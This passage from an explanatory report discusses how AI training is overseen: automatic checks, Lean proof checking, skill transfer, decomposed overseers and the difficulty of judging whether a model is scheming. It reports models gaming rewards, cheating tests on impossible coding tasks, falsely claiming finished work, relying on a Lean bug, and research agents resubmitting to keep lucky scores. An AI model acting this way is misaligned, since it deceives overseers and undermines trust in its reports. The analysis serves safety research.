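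A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, and reaching extra checkpoints can't raise it. However, an attempt that reaches every checkpoint and then ruins the final result also earns 1, because a checkpoint still counts even if the agent later undoes it. On app-operation tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded 59.7% of the time, close to the 62.7% for an agent trained on human-written tasks. The method needs an environment whose state a program can save and compare, and a climate report has no such environment.

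### How strong the overseers were

Most of these overseers were larger than the policy or had access to more information. A 70-billion-parameter verifier checked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier checked the Qwen3 models. Both verifiers could also consult web pages, while the policies answered from memory. Their success therefore provides little evidence about whether a weaker overseer can train a stronger policy.

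Magomere and colleagues came closer to that case, though they didn't train a policy to write the answers. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier checked text from much larger systems, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Its best accuracy score, 71.8, is below the level at which GPT-4o-mini became a poor training signal for Mahmoud and colleagues, although the two measures aren't quite the same. On Copilot's long answers, the verifier did little better than guessing with either FActScore's or VeriScore's instructions.

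Decomposition seems to help weak judges especially. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size agree more often with people's preferences, and the smallest judges improved most. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the same weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose by about 25 points for both, as it had for the original policy. Over this range, the verifier's accuracy mattered far more than the policy's size. This is mildly encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini may have been more capable than some of these policies.

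The overseers' advantage came largely from documents, so it would disappear if a policy went beyond what anyone had published. If the climate model combined existing data in a new way and reached a conclusion that appears in no study, VeriScore would find no support for it and lower the reward even if it were true, while the binary reward would stay at 1 even if the conclusion were false, because no document would contradict it.

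## Which tasks still need a decomposed overseer

Some conclusions are easy to check even though they appear in no published document. A program can verify the proof of a new theorem without looking anything up, and a test suite can test new software. Developers have relied heavily on such checks to train reasoning models, and the models improved greatly without anyone building an evaluation tree. Optimists expect that very few tasks will need a slow overseer. Programs can check a growing share of valuable work, and the skills that models learn from that work may carry over to everything else.

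### Rewards from automatic checks

Researchers call a reward from an automatic check a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used such rewards to train its R1-Zero model on problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects with definite answers. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For a programming problem, test cases showed whether the code worked. A further reward encouraged the right format, but nothing graded the reasoning.

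The model answered each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared the answers with one another. An answer with reward r received the score

(r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

and training made answers with positive scores more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1, a right answer scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The questions have to be ones that the model can sometimes solve, since 16 wrong answers give it nothing to learn from.

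R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in all. Comparing a boxed number with the right one costs almost nothing, but at ten dollars per judgment, the price in the climate example, grading those answers would have cost about $53 million.

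Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen policies exploit them during long training. They had no automatic check for ordinary conversation, so they used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps risked reward hacking. They say large-scale reinforcement learning is still an open problem for tasks such as writing. They also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long to run.

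### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, the part that validates proofs, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A Lean proof is therefore already a decomposition tree, and the kernel is an exact overseer that takes little compute to run. Because it checks every step, it accepts any sound proof, however long, and rejects an obfuscated argument even if only one of a thousand steps is wrong.

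The capability gap does little harm here. The kernel can check a step without access to the policy's reasons for choosing it, and people can rely on a proof that none of them could have found. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to the sphere smoothly, with nothing like a corner or crease in the matching. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the kernel accepted a proof that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof doesn't cover those claims, so mathematicians have to check them by reading the papers.

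One of them had helped develop the method behind a second proof of the result, but that proof had not yet been written in Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but added that "maybe it is nonsense", and started a project to write the missing Lean proof using other people's AI systems. Even a specialist may now prefer to wait for Lean's kernel to check a proof.

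But the kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement can look right and mean something else. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched about 10,000 problems from widely used Lean test sets, including several versions of the same sets. Their tools raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the tools could prove that there was a defect, such as a theorem with a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other. (Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so such a theorem is trivial to prove.)

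Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a valid proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Lean's reference manual recommends checking proofs from untrusted sources with a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement separately, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

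This still leaves room for tricks if the statement contains a blank for the solver to fill in. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The solver must fill the blank with a claim and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the hypothesis itself, since every claim is equivalent to itself. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, which is feasible because they are usually far shorter than the proof.

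### Whether the skills carry over

Most work has no proof checker, so the optimists' case depends heavily on skills carrying over from tasks that can be checked automatically to tasks that can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that they will, and said that models already generalize substantially in this way. He compared reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. Reinforcement learning likewise started with mathematics contests and has since spread to code and many other tasks. Amodei still had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

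DeepSeek's intermediate models allow a rough test of this claim. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
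| Dev3 | Examples that include writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Automatic checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Between DeepSeek's Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems added 15 points on the AIME and about 6 on AlpacaEval, while the Arena-Hard score fell by about 4. In the last stage, which introduced reward models, scores rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard. But DeepSeek wasn't trying to measure transfer, and the stages differ in several ways.

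In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward model scored each answer as a whole, without a reference answer.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
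|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects | Small model compares the final answer with a known one | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversations | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

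Training on mathematics with automatic checks also improved conversation, producing 45% of the AlpacaEval improvement that training on conversations produced, and 71% of the Arena-Hard improvement. But adding more questions with known answers didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters. A second judge gave lower scores but still rated the model trained on conversations clearly higher.

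Skills transferred even better in the other direction, since training on conversations improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with a modest reward model, without a tree or an answer key, therefore improved both kinds of skill. The models were small and answered in one turn without long reasoning, and their checkable questions all had short answers, so the results can't rule out better transfer in a much larger model trained on thousands of varied tasks, which is what Amodei expects.

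Using conversation as the test also has a problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) points out that people can judge ordinary writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. A model may have learned to write well from human feedback, in which case its writing reveals little about how it would do on tasks that people judge badly.

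### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also pass an automatic check without doing what people wanted. Bowkis and colleagues collected figures for two models from the first half of 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task 29% of the time. Cheating seems to be less common on easier tasks, but large training sets are likely to include some impossible ones by accident, as the defective Lean problems show. When a broken test gives honest attempts no reward, training can reinforce only attempts that cheat.

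Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, met the same problem in research. They gave nine Claude agents the task of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was

(accuracy achieved − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy),

so 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means that its mistakes did no harm. On judging which of two chat answers people prefer, two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Where an automatic score exists, agents can evidently do useful research without anyone grading their reasoning.

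But the agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could label answers without the weak model. On programming, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also submitted repeatedly and kept the lucky results. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

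When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't adapt it well enough. Still, someone had to read the agents' work to find the shortcuts, and test an idea elsewhere to learn that it might not transfer. An evaluation tree could do part of this reading by checking where each improvement came from and whether the method used information it shouldn't have had.

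Training on correctness alone can make a model's reasoning harder to read. R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that when his former team at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became worse at telling right ones from wrong ones as training went on.

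### Tasks on which people are reliably wrong

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, but it may still be easy to judge. For example, nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, yet people can easily tell whether a picture contains one. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

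One such task is deciding whether the next AI model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Developers can't release the model and wait for a disaster, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about real-world behavior. Scientists have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible substance carried light waves, and physicists abandoned the idea only after later experiments. Developers who wrongly trust a dangerous model might not be able to correct the mistake.

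Asking more people doesn't help when most of them are wrong. Before the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 41.3% of the time. If 101 people judged a claim independently with that accuracy, the majority would be right only about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debates, and the majority of 101 independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 94% of the time. The actual weighted vote was right only 65.3% of the time, presumably because people often make the same mistakes.

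Splitting the task may not help either. Bowkis and colleagues' first objection is that many of the pieces will still need judgment. A tree might split "Is this model scheming?" into questions about separate experiments, but someone still has to decide how much a result from a small, artificial model reveals about a large one. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. The same difficulty arises in a tree for the climate report, where someone has to decide how much weight to give a study from a single country.

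Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful when the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but consider how often this happens an open question. The pieces may have to be much easier. Suppose people judge the whole correctly 60% of the time, and the tree's conclusion is right only if every piece is. For the tree to do better, people have to judge each piece correctly more than 90% of the time if there are five independent pieces, and 97.5% of the time if there are twenty.

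### Ten papers that share an assumption

The second objection applies even if people judge every piece correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, so if that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose that, before reading any papers, the developers think the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, which has a 10% chance, a scheming model passes them all. The probability that a scheming model passes any one test is then

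0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%.

An overseer that evaluates each paper separately could work this out correctly ten times. If it then multiplied the results, it would conclude that a scheming model passes all ten tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. But the true probability is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 10.1%.

Once the model has passed every test, the chance that it is scheming is therefore 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9.2%. The overseer would estimate about 0.25%, which is 36 times too low.

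| Papers, all favorable | Chance of scheming if the papers were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After the first few papers, more of the same kind add almost nothing, and testing the theory would help far more. If one more study cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall from 9.2% to 1.1%.

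A decomposed overseer can be designed to do this. Before combining the papers, it can identify what they all assume and estimate how likely that assumption is to be true. This should work fairly well for a climate report, where ten studies of food waste might all use the same estimate of what households throw away, since that estimate would appear in their methods sections. It works less well when nobody knows what the papers have in common. If copies of one model wrote all the papers, for example, the papers could share a blind spot that no methods section mentions. Bowkis and colleagues add that the papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related.

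Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that lets a debater be unsure where a flaw is, accounts for correlated errors only by assuming the worst case. If each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, the protocol's guarantee can't put the chance that all ten are wrong below 10%, even if the papers are independent and the true chance is one in ten billion. The guarantee is safe, but it would give a developer little reason to collect more evidence.

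A smaller body of evidence would be easier to combine. Developers could ask an agent to choose the most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a few new studies that capture the larger collection's findings, and scoring them by how well another agent can use them to predict the collection's conclusions. That score is an automatic check, but studies that reproduce the collection's conclusions will also reproduce any mistake the papers share.

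### Matching the overseer to the task

| Task | Best-supported overseer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, problems with known answers, well-tested programs | Automatic check | It is accurate and can score millions of attempts at little cost |
| Everyday writing and advice | Judge that reads the whole answer | People and reward models can usually recognize a good answer |
| Factual answers of a few paragraphs | Judge with access to documents, reading the whole answer | It reduced errors about as much as claim-by-claim checks, faster and with less harm to helpfulness |
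| Long reports based on many sources | Decomposed overseer | One reading misses too much, and an all-or-nothing verdict would reject nearly every report |
| Long projects with a final test | Automatic check, plus a decomposed review of the record | The test can miss cheating and damage elsewhere |
| Safety assessments and similar judgments | None yet | People misjudge the pieces, and no method reliably combines them |

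The second and third rows cover much of what people ask of a chatbot, and the evidence there is against using an elaborate tree. Replacing Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 3-billion-parameter one made little difference on Arena-Hard. The rubric experiments support the same conclusion, since one overall rating based on a list of criteria worked better than a separate rating for each criterion.

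The evidence for the fourth row is mostly indirect. Judges lose less accuracy on long records when they assess individual steps, and checking claims has improved shorter answers, but none of these experiments used a decomposed overseer to train a policy to write forty-page reports. A tree is the best option for that row largely because the alternatives have obvious faults.

Programs can do part of the evaluation of a long report. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, observes that more work is verifiable than it seems if the parts of a task are counted separately. A program can redo the arithmetic in a climate report and confirm that each quotation appears in its source. An evaluation might cost 100 times as much as writing the report, with nearly all of that cost coming from the 400 smallest questions in its tree. If programs could settle 300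 of those questions, the evaluation would cost only about 25 times as much as writing the report. The remaining hundred would include the hardest ones, such as whether the report omits an important study.

Developers can test whether a tree helps with such questions before they train on its verdicts. In his talk, Leike recommends adding a flaw to finished work, so that the researchers know which version is worse even if they can't say how good the original was. For a climate report, they could delete a contrary study and see whether the tree prefers the original more often than a single reader does. It is hard to make such flaws resemble the ones a policy would produce. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably, and measuring how much closer each kind of oversight brings them to the experts' verdicts. To test the ten-papers problem fairly, the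 tasks would have to include evidence with connections that only the experts know about.
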